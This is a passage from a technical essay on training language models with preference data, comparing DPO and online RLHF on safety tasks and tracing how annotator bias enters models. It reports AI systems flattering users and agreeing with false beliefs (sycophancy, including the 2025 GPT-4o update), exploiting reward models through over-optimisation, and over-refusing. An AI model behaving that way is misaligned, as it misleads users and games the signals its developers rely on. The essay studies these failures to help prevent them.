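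Part of the saving came from choosing which pairs to label. Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which predicted separately which answer would win. For each prompt, the algorithm selected for labeling the pair on which their predictions differed most. When a user asked whether a comment was positive or negative, a label comparing "positive" with "Neutral" was worth paying for, but one comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have given the reward model almost no new information.

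The saving may be smaller with real annotators. Another reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated all the labels without delay. People would have to label more than 300 separate batches, and training would pause for each one. The prompts covered general topics such as writing, coding and science, and the researchers didn't test safety.

A reward model also needs new labels from time to time, most often because the answers of the model being trained have drifted away from the labelled pairs. A developer can check for this by having people label a few hundred recent pairs and measuring how often the reward model agrees with them. At $0.67 each, 300 comparisons cost about $200 and are enough to detect a ten-percentage-point drop in agreement. If agreement has fallen, the developer should buy more labels on recent answers before training further.

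A change of policy can make labels obsolete even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a developer's clinicians decide that the reply to the painkiller question should always ask about suicide. Annotators who followed the old guidelines may have marked asking about suicide as intrusive, so a reward model trained on their choices would penalise replies that follow the new policy. The developer would have to relabel the affected pairs and rewrite any demonstrations written under the old policy, which costs more per example. If the labels came from an AI judge applying a written rule, the developer could edit the rule and run the judge again.

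A reward model can also save money in iterative DPO. In each round, a developer can sample new pairs, use the reward model's scores to pick the preferred answer in each pair, and pay people only for the regular checks instead of buying labels for every round.

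## Whether fresh samples from the model make the difference

A reward model can score a million new answers, but its information about people's preferences comes only from the pairs they labelled. Suppose clinicians compare 1,000 pairs of replies to questions like the painkiller one. DPO learns from those 1,000 choices directly, and online RLHF learns from them through a reward model. Processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any, a basic result in information theory called the data-processing inequality.

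*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) found in a careful comparison that online training outperformed offline training, even though sampling should in theory gain nothing. The paper proves that RLHF and DPO produce the same model if training finds the exact optimum and the reward model can represent the same scoring functions as the language model.

One study compared offline and online training with the DPO loss, using small Pythia models that summarised posts. Both versions used the same SFT model, human comparisons and number of updates. The offline version trained on the human-labelled pairs. For the online version, the researchers trained a reward model on those pairs, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the language model, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest. GPT-4o judged the results, and the online version's win rate was 10 to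 12 points higher at every data set size they tried. Online training also improved a model already trained with DPO on the human pairs, without any new human labels.

### A reply that nobody compared

DPO and RLHF may come apart because the pairs cover only a few of the replies a model could give. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has just three possible replies. The reference model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. The data contain one pair, in which the first reply beat the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained model's probabilities for those two replies, the DPO loss is

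$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss falls to zero whenever $b$ is zero, however small $a$ is. Xu and colleagues give the reference model and the two final models below. The models partway through training are invented, and the losses assume a $\beta$ of 0.1:

| Model | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Reply nobody compared | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
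| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Partway, improving as intended | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Partway, drifting | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.49 |
| A possible result of DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Result of PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drifting model has a lower DPO loss than the model that gives the preferred reply 90% of the time. In the painkiller pair, the preferred reply is the bare refusal and the rejected one states a dangerous amount. The third reply could be the clinician's answer or an advertisement for stronger tablets, and the loss would be the same. PPO can't drift to a reply that the reference model never gives, because the KL penalty for it would be infinite. Xu and colleagues prove that every solution PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach every solution that minimises the DPO loss.

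The example is extreme. Real language models give every reply some probability, so the penalty would be large but finite. Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), also object that the example assumes annotators who never disagree and a learned reward that can be wrong by any amount. They show that a much smaller error is enough. Suppose the rewards DPO learns for the two compared replies are each only 0.05 too low. With $\beta$ at 0.1, each reply's probability is then $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, of what it should be. If the two replies should have had all the probability, 39% of it now goes to the reply that nobody compared.

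### The 2024 experiment on safety data

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on safety, using Llama 2 7B and the comparisons from the Safe RLHF project. If both responses in a pair were safe, they preferred the more helpful one, and otherwise the safer one. The table gives helpfulness relative to Beaver, the model that the project had released:

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
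| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses were unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both were safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, two rounds | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
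| PPO from the general SFT model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after further SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

PPO worked even from the weak starting model, while DPO needed several changes to work well. SFT on safe responses made the model's outputs more like the responses in the preference pairs, which raised both safety and helpfulness. Removing the pairs with two safe responses made the model safer but much less helpful. Only those pairs taught it to choose between safe replies, as it would have to between a cold refusal and a caring answer to the painkiller question.

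For iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues used a learned reward model to label each round's new responses. Two rounds were enough to match PPO on safety. Helpfulness stayed near −3 throughout, and Xu and colleagues don't explain why. Refusing almost everything could produce this pattern, but they don't report refusal rates.

Xu and colleagues did all the scoring in this experiment with the Safe RLHF project's learned reward and cost models, which they had kept out of training. But a reward model trained on the same project's comparisons could share some of those models' mistakes, which would favour PPO and iterative DPO over basic DPO. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4 on a different data set of helpful and harmless dialogue, PPO's response beat basic DPO's in 42% of cases and lost in 30%. It beat iterative DPO's in 36% and lost in 28%, a much smaller lead than the helpfulness scores above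 would suggest.

PPO also needed careful tuning to get these results. With ordinary settings and a small batch, it reduced a coding model's success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues raised the rate to 44.4% by rescaling the advantages, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model. Without these changes, a developer might do better with DPO than with PPO.

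### Keeping the model near the data

Song and colleagues explain the online advantage by coverage, which is how well the data represent the replies that a trained model might give. They measure it by the largest ratio between a trained policy's probability for a reply and the reference model's:

$$C = \max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the reference model gives the clinician's reply once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model nearly always gives it, the ratio is close to 1,000. Song and colleagues prove that the trained model's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned rewards on the reference model's replies, so the guarantee is weaker when $C$ is larger.

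For DPO, $C$ has to be bounded for every policy the model could represent. For online RLHF, it only has to be bounded for policies close to the reference model, provided the scores are limited. If every score is between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL between the RLHF policy and the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$, which is 20 when $R'$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Developers can enforce this range by clipping the scores. DPO has no separate score to clip, and it measures drift only on the replies in its pairs.

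If this is the main reason for the gap, fresh samples should help even when nobody scores them. Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO, which runs DPO on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on unlabelled samples from the current model. On summaries by a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and drifted less from the reference model (49 compared with 69). It still did worse than PPO had done in earlier work with the same set-up. Keeping the model near the reference therefore seems to provide part of the benefit. Song and colleagues suggest that reward models may also generalise better to new replies.

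*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) adds that coverage can improve as training proceeds. Each round of DPO moves the model closer to the target, so its next samples include more good replies and comparing them provides more information. In a simplified mathematical setting with large enough batches, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Methods limited to samples from the starting model are provably slower.

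If clinicians label each new batch, fresh samples help because each batch adds new human judgements. That explanation doesn't apply when a reward model does the labelling, so the benefit needs a different one.

### When the good reply is rare

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when fresh samples matter. They separated the effect of sampling from that of the negative gradient, the part of an update that lowers the probability of particular responses. PPO uses both, basic DPO uses only the negative gradient, and SFT on preferred responses uses neither.

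They rewarded models based on the length of their answers because this let them measure success exactly. One reward favoured very short answers, which the reference model rarely wrote. Another favoured answers of about 203 tokens, the average in the data. They also varied how many samples they collected before updating the model, since larger batches mean more updates use text from an older version of the model.

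When the reward favored very short answers, PPO did better the fresher its samples were, and DPO, which has a negative gradient that lowers the probability of rejected responses, did much better than SFT trained on the preferred responses. When the reward favored average-length answers, neither fresh samples nor the negative gradient made much difference. Combining them worked best when good answers were rare. DPO on the model's own fresh samples learned faster than offline DPO, PPO and online versions of SFT, and reached a better result.

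Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to how the methods shift probability among responses. SFT raises the probability of all the good responses in the data, so each one gains only a little. Methods that use a negative gradient or fresh samples concentrate probability on a few high-scoring responses, so they can move further from the reference model in the same number of updates.

Fresh samples may also limit likelihood displacement. In Razin and colleagues' example with "No" and "Never", an online method would soon have sampled "Yes", and a competent scorer would have penalized it.

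A safety-trained model already refuses plainly harmful requests most of the time, so Tajwar and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of method should matter little for those requests. The same model probably gives the clinician's answer to the painkiller question only rarely, so fresh samples should help more there, as long as the model sometimes produces that answer.

### When judging is simpler than writing

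Swamy and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the generation-verification gap. They compare training to learning about a maze, where judging a route only requires knowing that it should reach the exit without going through a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Learning the rule for judging routes should take fewer examples, and reinforcement learning can then search for routes that satisfy it.

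DPO does not use a separate reward model. It computes a reply's score from the probabilities of its tokens, so it has to learn how each word affects everything that follows, which is as hard as learning to write the reply. With unlimited comparisons, DPO would eventually learn this. With a limited number, the learning problem is easier for online RLHF, because it only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

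Swamy and colleagues tested several other explanations before settling on this one. Generating examples for almost three times as many prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that online training didn't do better simply because it provided more examples. When the training pairs came entirely from the SFT model and GPT-4o chose the winners, one round of online training from the SFT model was no better than offline DPO, but a round that started from the DPO model still improved that model. Ordinary reward models also predicted unseen comparisons more accurately than the rewards implied by DPO, although both learned from the same data.

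They then removed the gap in two ways. In one experiment, the models wrote two-word summaries, so writing was hardly more complex than judging. Online training raised the win rate by only about one point. In the other, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's words match those of a human-written one. A judge would have to know the human summary for each post, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement over offline DPO, although another pass of offline DPO improved the score slightly.

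These are the most direct tests of any of the explanations, and both came out as Swamy and colleagues predicted. But the two-word result also fits the coverage explanation, since a modest data set can include most of the sensible two-word summaries of a post. Coverage doesn't explain the ROUGE-L result as easily, because those summaries were of normal length. The reward model may also have predicted ROUGE-L poorly, which would make online training fail under any explanation that requires a good reward model. Developers can draw much the same lesson from both readings, that sampling is worthwhile when a reward model can learn to judge responses well from the labels they have.

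Swamy and colleagues also argue that a difference in regularisation can't explain the whole gap, because both versions used the same DPO penalty. That argument is weaker than it looks, because DPO applies the penalty only to the replies in its pairs. The online pairs contained the model's own replies, so the penalty acted on different text in each version.

### Whether safety has such a gap

Safety covers tasks with very different gaps, and even the painkiller question has parts that are easy to judge and parts that aren't. No one in these studies measured the gap for safety, so the last column is a prediction:

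| Task | Writing a good reply | Judging a reply | Likely gain from fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a plain request for a bomb recipe | Easy, since a stock refusal will do | Easy | Small |
| Answering the painkiller question usefully without stating a harmful quantity | Hard, because the user could be a parent, a student or someone in danger | Fairly easy, because a judge can check for a quantity and for urgent advice | Large |
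| Deciding whether to ask the user about suicide, and how | Hard | Hard, because experts disagree | Small, and possibly negative |

The prediction for stock refusals follows from the two-word summaries, since a model that only needs to produce one of a few standard sentences has little to learn from its own samples.

The maze comparison breaks down for the third task. If the raters aren't following a common rule, a reward model can't learn a simple one from ratings like the three psychiatrists'. It may instead learn a simple but wrong rule, such as preferring replies that name a helpline, and sampling would then find the replies that exploit it.

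A developer could estimate how much online training would help before paying for it. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a full-sized one, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. The same test would work with safety labels. If small and large reward models match clinicians' judgments of new replies equally often, and both do so often, judging is probably simple enough for fresh samples to help. If both do badly, the developer should improve the labels or the written rule first.

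### Freshness or the loss function

Xu and colleagues compared basic DPO with PPO, which differ in both their loss and their samples. Lanchantin and colleagues later separated the two by running DPO at different degrees of freshness. All their versions started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even the offline version trained on the model's own responses, sampled before training began, so any advantage of the online versions came from renewing the samples. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test general helpfulness, here with GPT-4o as the judge, and Math500 is a set of mathematics problems:

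| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, samples renewed with a model updated every 10 steps | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| Online GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both did much better than offline DPO. The samples didn't have to be completely fresh in mathematics, where updating the sampling model only every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. On the general prompts, training was too unstable at that interval. Less frequent updates can lower costs because a developer can generate a large batch of replies in parallel while training continues.

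These results make the difference in loss a less likely reason that PPO beat DPO in the 2024 experiment. More likely reasons are how often the samples were renewed and how well each method was tuned. But Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one model and no safety tasks. Their reward model for general prompts also favoured long answers, and responses grew longer during online training. The same bias would favour the page of toxicology in answer to the painkiller question.

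Fresh samples don't suit every model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on either a fixed set of responses from various models or responses from the model itself. The same preference model labelled everything, so only the source of the responses differed. The table shows the change in AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points:

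| Model and starting point | Fixed responses | Its own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Llama-3, after a round on the fixed responses | +0.10 | +12.84 |
| Zephyr-7B, after SFT only | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Zephyr, after a round on the fixed responses | +3.00 | +12.51 |
| Phi-2 | +0.16 | −1.60 |
| Phi-2, after a round on the fixed responses | +0.47 | −1.05 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own responses as from training on the fixed ones, while Zephyr gained less than half as much. After one round on the fixed responses, Zephyr also gained more from its own. Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment has two stages, in which a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer and later needs high-quality responses close to what it currently generates. Phi-2 apparently never left the first stage, and training on its own samples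 made it slightly worse.

This fits with what Tajwar and colleagues found, as long as the model can still produce the rare good replies when sampled. A weak model's samples may contain no good replies, whereas a fixed data set can include some from stronger models. For safety, the closest parallel is a model like Manacá, which complied with nearly every harmful request. Two of its own samples would usually both be harmful, so the developer should start with outside responses or SFT.

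When a model already refuses most harmful requests, its own samples are mostly refusals. Razin and colleagues found that DPO on pairs of such samples reduced refusals, while DPO on pairs of responses from other models didn't. This shows that a response isn't useful for safety training merely because the model wrote it. However, they drew the model's samples before training, so their results don't show what would have happened with new samples drawn during training.

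### Newer results on safety data

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, compared offline and online training on PKU-SafeRLHF. Their online method, SAIL, applies a DPO-style objective to pairs that the current model has just written. They also tried SAIL with an extra penalty for giving low probability to replies that the reference model would be likely to write. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the data set:

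| Method | Won | Tied | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26% | 14% | −2.21 |
| SAIL | 29% | 0% | −2.00 |
| SAIL with the extra penalty | 43% | 6% | −0.89 |

Fresh samples alone made little difference. If a tie counts as half a win, DPO scores 33% and SAIL 29%, which reverses their order. The penalty helped much more. It is an average over the reference model's replies, so in principle a developer could calculate it without sampling from the model being trained. That would support the coverage explanation's emphasis on staying close to the reference model, though Song and colleagues' penalty works in the opposite direction, penalizing the model for writing what the reference model wouldn't.

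The experiment can't settle whether fresh samples make the difference, because the model had only 0.5 billion parameters and the single win rate doesn't separate harmful compliance from over-refusal or poor writing. The only reward model that Wu and colleagues list for this data set is the Safe RLHF project's reward model, which scores helpfulness. They don't list the project's cost model, which scores harm. If the helpfulness model labelled the new pairs, SAIL's training may have done little to favour safer responses.

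On-policy consistency training, the self-distillation method that Han and colleagues tested against jailbreaks, got better results than SFT. These results also don't show whether fresh samples made the difference, because the teacher graded every token and SFT used different training settings. The evidence for using fresh samples in safety training therefore comes mostly from experiments in summarisation, mathematics and general helpfulness, along with a 2024 experiment whose scorers may have been biased towards the winning methods.

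### A decisive safety experiment

A better experiment would start every version from the same model and use the same prompts, human labels, loss, KL penalty and number of updates. Using the DPO loss throughout would be easiest, because it works with both old and new samples. The versions would then differ only in where the responses come from and who labels them:

| Version | Responses in the pairs | Who labels them | What the comparison with the row above isolates |
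|---|---|---|---|
| A | The original data set | Clinicians | – |
| B | Sampled once, from the starting model | A reward model trained on A's labels | Using the model's own responses and a learned judge |
| C | Renewed every few updates | The same reward model | Freshness |
| D | Renewed on the same schedule | Clinicians | New human judgements |

Version B changes two things at once, so the developer could add a version in which clinicians label the responses sampled from the starting model. Swamy and colleagues sampled their online pairs from the model as it was before each run, so they mainly compared A with B. Lanchantin and colleagues compared B with C. This difference is one reason their results are hard to combine, even though both papers describe a gap between offline and online training.

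D would be expensive, but it could be small. If D did much better than C, the benefit of online training would come mainly from new human labels, and a developer who couldn't afford those labels should expect less from sampling.

The explanations also lead to different predictions. If coverage is the main reason, adding a KL penalty on unlabelled samples should bring A close to C. If the generation-verification gap is the main reason, C should do clearly better on questions with specific things to check but have almost no advantage on stock refusals. If the rarity of good replies matters most, C's advantage should depend on how often the starting model already answers well, which the developer can measure before training. The experiment would therefore need at least two starting models, one that already refuses most harmful requests and one that doesn't.

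The evaluation should report harmful compliance, over-refusal and the quality of sensitive replies separately, using judges not used in training. Clinicians should rate some of the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The evaluation would also need far more prompts than most of these studies used. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful replies from 2% to 1%, a developer needs about 2,300 test prompts for each model.

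## How annotator bias passes into the model

The usefulness of fresh samples depends on the judgements behind their scores. The people who write and compare answers make mistakes, share habits and disagree with each other. All three problems produce disputable labels, but they affect the trained model differently and need different remedies.

### Random error, shared bias and disagreement

Random errors happen when an annotator misreads a reply or clicks the wrong button. Suppose that 90% of careful annotators would prefer the clinician's answer to the bare refusal, and that annotators flip 20% of their labels by accident. The share of labels favouring the clinician's answer is then

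$$0.9\times 0.8 + 0.1\times 0.2 = 0.74$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the true reward gap is $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.20, but the gap fitted to the noisy labels is $\log(0.74/0.26)$, or 1.05. The clinician's answer still ranks first, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

Noise shrinks the largest gaps most. If 99.9% of careful annotators would reject a reply that states a lethal amount, the gap falls from 6.9 to 1.4. For a mild preference of 60%, it falls only from 0.41 to 0.24. The first gap is 17 times as large as the second without noise, but less than six times as large with it.

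More labels help with random error. The majority of five labels on the same pair favours the clinician's answer 89% of the time, and the majority of 25 does so more than 99% of the time. More labels don't restore the size of the gap, though. Even with a million, only 74% would favour the clinician's answer. A developer who knows the flip rate can recover the true figure as $(0.74-0.2)/(1-0.4) = 0.9$. The developer can estimate that rate by having two annotators label pairs with an obvious answer. If each flips 20% of labels, they will agree 68% of the time.

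A shared bias is a preference that most annotators have and the developer doesn't want, such as a liking for long, flattering, confident or overcautious replies. Suppose sounding confident is worth 0.2 of reward to them. Between two otherwise equal replies, they pick the confident one 55% of the time, which a developer would hardly notice. But the best policy multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the bias multiplies the odds of a confident reply by $e^{2}$, or 7.4. A model that sounded confident in 10% of its replies before training would do so in 45% afterward. More labels don't help, because new annotators share the preference and the reward model only learns the 0.2 more precisely.

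When annotators really disagree, training can instead turn a narrow majority among them into near-unanimity in the model. Suppose 60% of clinicians want the reply to the painkiller question to ask about suicide outright, 40% don't, and each picks the reply they prefer 90% of the time. Then 58% of the labels favour asking, a log-odds gap of 0.32. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that initially asked half the time would end up asking 96% of the time.

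| Problem | Effect through demonstrations | Effect through preference pairs | Effect through reward scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | The model writes bad answers about as often as the writers did | DPO averages a flipped label with similar pairs, or memorises it | Gaps between scores shrink |
| Shared bias | The model copies the habit at the writers' rate | The favoured style gains probability relative to the reference model | Every reply in that style gets a bonus, including new ones |
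| Disagreement | The model gives each side's answer in proportion to its writers | The majority's answer takes most of the probability | The score averages the two sides, and training magnifies the majority's lead |

### How far people disagree about safety

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected enough ratings in *DICES Dataset* to distinguish chance disagreement from differences in raters' standards. The dataset covers 350 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot. Each was rated by the same 104 people in the United States, who remained after 19 others were removed for careless work. A rater's judgment of a conversation counted as "unsafe" if they answered yes to any question about harm, bias, misinformation or similar faults.

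The majority of raters disagreed with safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts judged a conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe in 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%. With 104 ratings per conversation, careless errors should mostly cancel out, so the gap probably comes from different standards. Part of it may come from majority voting, because a conversation that 45 of the 104 raters found unsafe would still count as safe. A developer who replaced experts with a larger crowd would train the model towards the more permissive standard.

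Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Ratings of the same response differed in 85% of cases. That figure overstates the conflict because even a one-point difference on a five-point scale counted as disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a stricter measure, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For toxicity, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups the researchers compared.

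Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. But agreement was low within every group too, so a developer can predict little about a person's ratings from their group. PRISM, another data set built to study such differences, has input from 1,500 people (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, 2024).

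Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models, each on one group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. Annotators' preferences do affect the model, though these effects are modest.

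### Where sycophancy comes from

The best-studied shared bias is sycophancy. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found it in five leading AI assistants in 2023. They also analysed a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic and, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), found that annotators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

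Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference grows during training. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and split the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. In this notation, their result is that optimal training multiplies the odds of agreement by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{corrects}\big]}$$

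where each average is over the reference model's own replies. If every agreeing reply scores 0.2 higher, this gives the factor of 7.4 again. But the exponential gives great weight to rare replies with very high scores. Suppose half of the replies agree with the user. All corrections score 0.5, while 99% of the agreeing replies score 0.3 and the other 1% score 1.5. The average agreeing reply scores 0.31, so the reward model appears to favour honesty. With $\beta$ at 1, training does reduce agreement, from 50% to 46%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, agreement rises to 99.5%.

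Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many factual questions that included a user's mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled $N$ replies from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest score. A larger $N$ produced more sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less on the others. Harder optimisation therefore amplified the reward model's existing preference, which favoured correction on most prompts. Even so, a PPO-trained version of the model was more sycophantic overall than the SFT version.

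A model can also become sycophantic without anyone rewarding agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% after DPO. Much of its preference data came from delta learning, in which the response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was always labeled as better than the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. The larger Qwen model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

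Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed produced 0.6%. Yet the pairs looked harmless. A search of the full data set of about 260,000 pairs found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none of these showed sycophantic agreement. Blank and colleagues also tried Goodfire's method of ranking and deleting suspect pairs, but it had little effect, even when they removed 60,000 pairs.

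If one teacher model, $C$, writes every preferred response and another, $R$, writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels under the DPO loss is $\log\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$. DPO therefore moves the student towards whatever makes $C$ different from $R$, including behaviours that appear in none of the training responses. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of teachers, the log-ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

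Sycophancy can also come from pretraining and SFT, not only from preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions from five families. Models that had only been pretrained already shifted their answers in response to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Giving up a stated answer after an objection with no argument was mostly absent from these base models and appeared from SFT onwards. In OLMo 2 this behaviour increased at every later stage, while in Tülu 3 it was highest after SFT and DPO reduced it.

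Blank and colleagues also found that sycophancy fell slightly after DPO in Tülu 3, which used pairs judged by GPT-4o. When they rebuilt those pairs with the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. The choice of responses seems to matter more than the use of DPO.

Yao and colleagues warn that a model can change its answer less often after training even though users' claims influence it more. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts its preference by more than the lead its original answer had. If a base model prefers the right answer by 1 point of log-odds and the claim shifts that preference by 2, the model changes its answer. If training raises the lead to 6 and the effect of the claim to 3, the model keeps its answer, although the claim affects it more than before. Comparing models on questions where they had equal leads before the claim would avoid mistaking a larger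 lead for less influence.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

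A small change in weights can reverse what a combined reward favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 below an honest one, and user feedback scores it 0.9 above. With weights of 90% and 10%, flattery loses by 0.18. With weights of 70% and 30%, it wins by 0.06. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the first mixture cuts the odds of flattery to about a sixth and the second nearly doubles them. (OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.)

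OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the new model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a small trial had liked it. The trial was very unlikely to reveal the sycophancy, because a developer can't detect a bias by asking people who share it, and the trial used the same kind of people whose ratings had helped to cause the problem.

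Thumbs-up ratings may be especially prone to this bias because the person who asked the question also grades the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models trained on such ratings are more sycophantic than models trained on labels from independent raters, since people who hold a mistaken belief tend to reward a reply that agrees with it. They haven't tested this, but a developer could test it cheaply by having other people rate a sample of the same conversations.

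### Which method amplifies bias most

SFT may transmit the least annotator bias and online RLHF the most. SFT copies the habits of the people who wrote the reference responses. DPO fits the annotators' bias once, on a fixed set of preference pairs, while online RLHF keeps generating new replies and reinforces those that exploit the bias.

Results from one pipeline support the first step of this ordering well. When Blank and colleagues ran SFT on just the preferred responses from the Olmo 3 pairs, sycophancy rose less than half as much as with DPO. Six other methods that learn from good and bad responses, including IPO and KTO, raised it at least as much as DPO. But the Tülu 3 results show that SFT can introduce a fault that DPO later reduces, so a developer can't assume demonstrations are safe.

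DPO fits the bias only once and has no separate scorer to exploit, but it can still exaggerate a preference in the pairs far beyond what the annotators wanted, as it did with the 81 bold headings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC on models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, meaning that the models kept improving on the training objective while their real quality got worse.

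There is less evidence that online RLHF is worse than DPO. Online RLHF certainly over-optimises, as in Bai and colleagues' models that reassured nearly everyone, and Shapira and colleagues' larger samples had the same effect on a smaller scale. In theory, though, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, so the factor of 7.4 applies to both. Ali and colleagues found that DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO when they trained both on the same ratings. If DPO follows the ratings more closely, it probably absorbs more of the raters' biases. But in other experiments, online methods worked at least as well as DPO, so the weak GRPO result may reflect how the researchers set up GRPO.

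The main reason to expect more exploitation from online training is that it tries more replies. In the example with rare high-scoring flattery, one reply in 200 is of this kind, so a data set of 1,000 pairs would contain about ten. An online run that samples a million replies would find about 5,000 and reinforce each one, making the next more likely. However, a developer can watch the samples during an online run and relabel them when a slogan starts to spread. To settle the question, someone would have to give DPO and online RLHF the same deliberately biased labels and measure how far each spreads the bias.

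### What rankings leave out

Even perfect comparisons can mislead, because they record which reply is better without recording by how much. Suppose three people ask the painkiller question in the same words. The annotators know each person's situation but the model doesn't, so it must give all of them the same answer. The invented figures below show how much each answer is worth to each person:

| User | Answer that states the quantity | Answer that warns and asks |
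|---|---|---|
| Nursing student | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Person with toothache | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Person considering suicide | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.4 |

The first answer wins two comparisons out of three, so the fitted reward gap favours it by $\log 2$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies its odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, although the second answer does much more good overall. If the first answer were worth 0.7 to the person considering suicide, it would do more good in total than the second, but the labels would be the same, so no training method could distinguish the two cases using only those labels.

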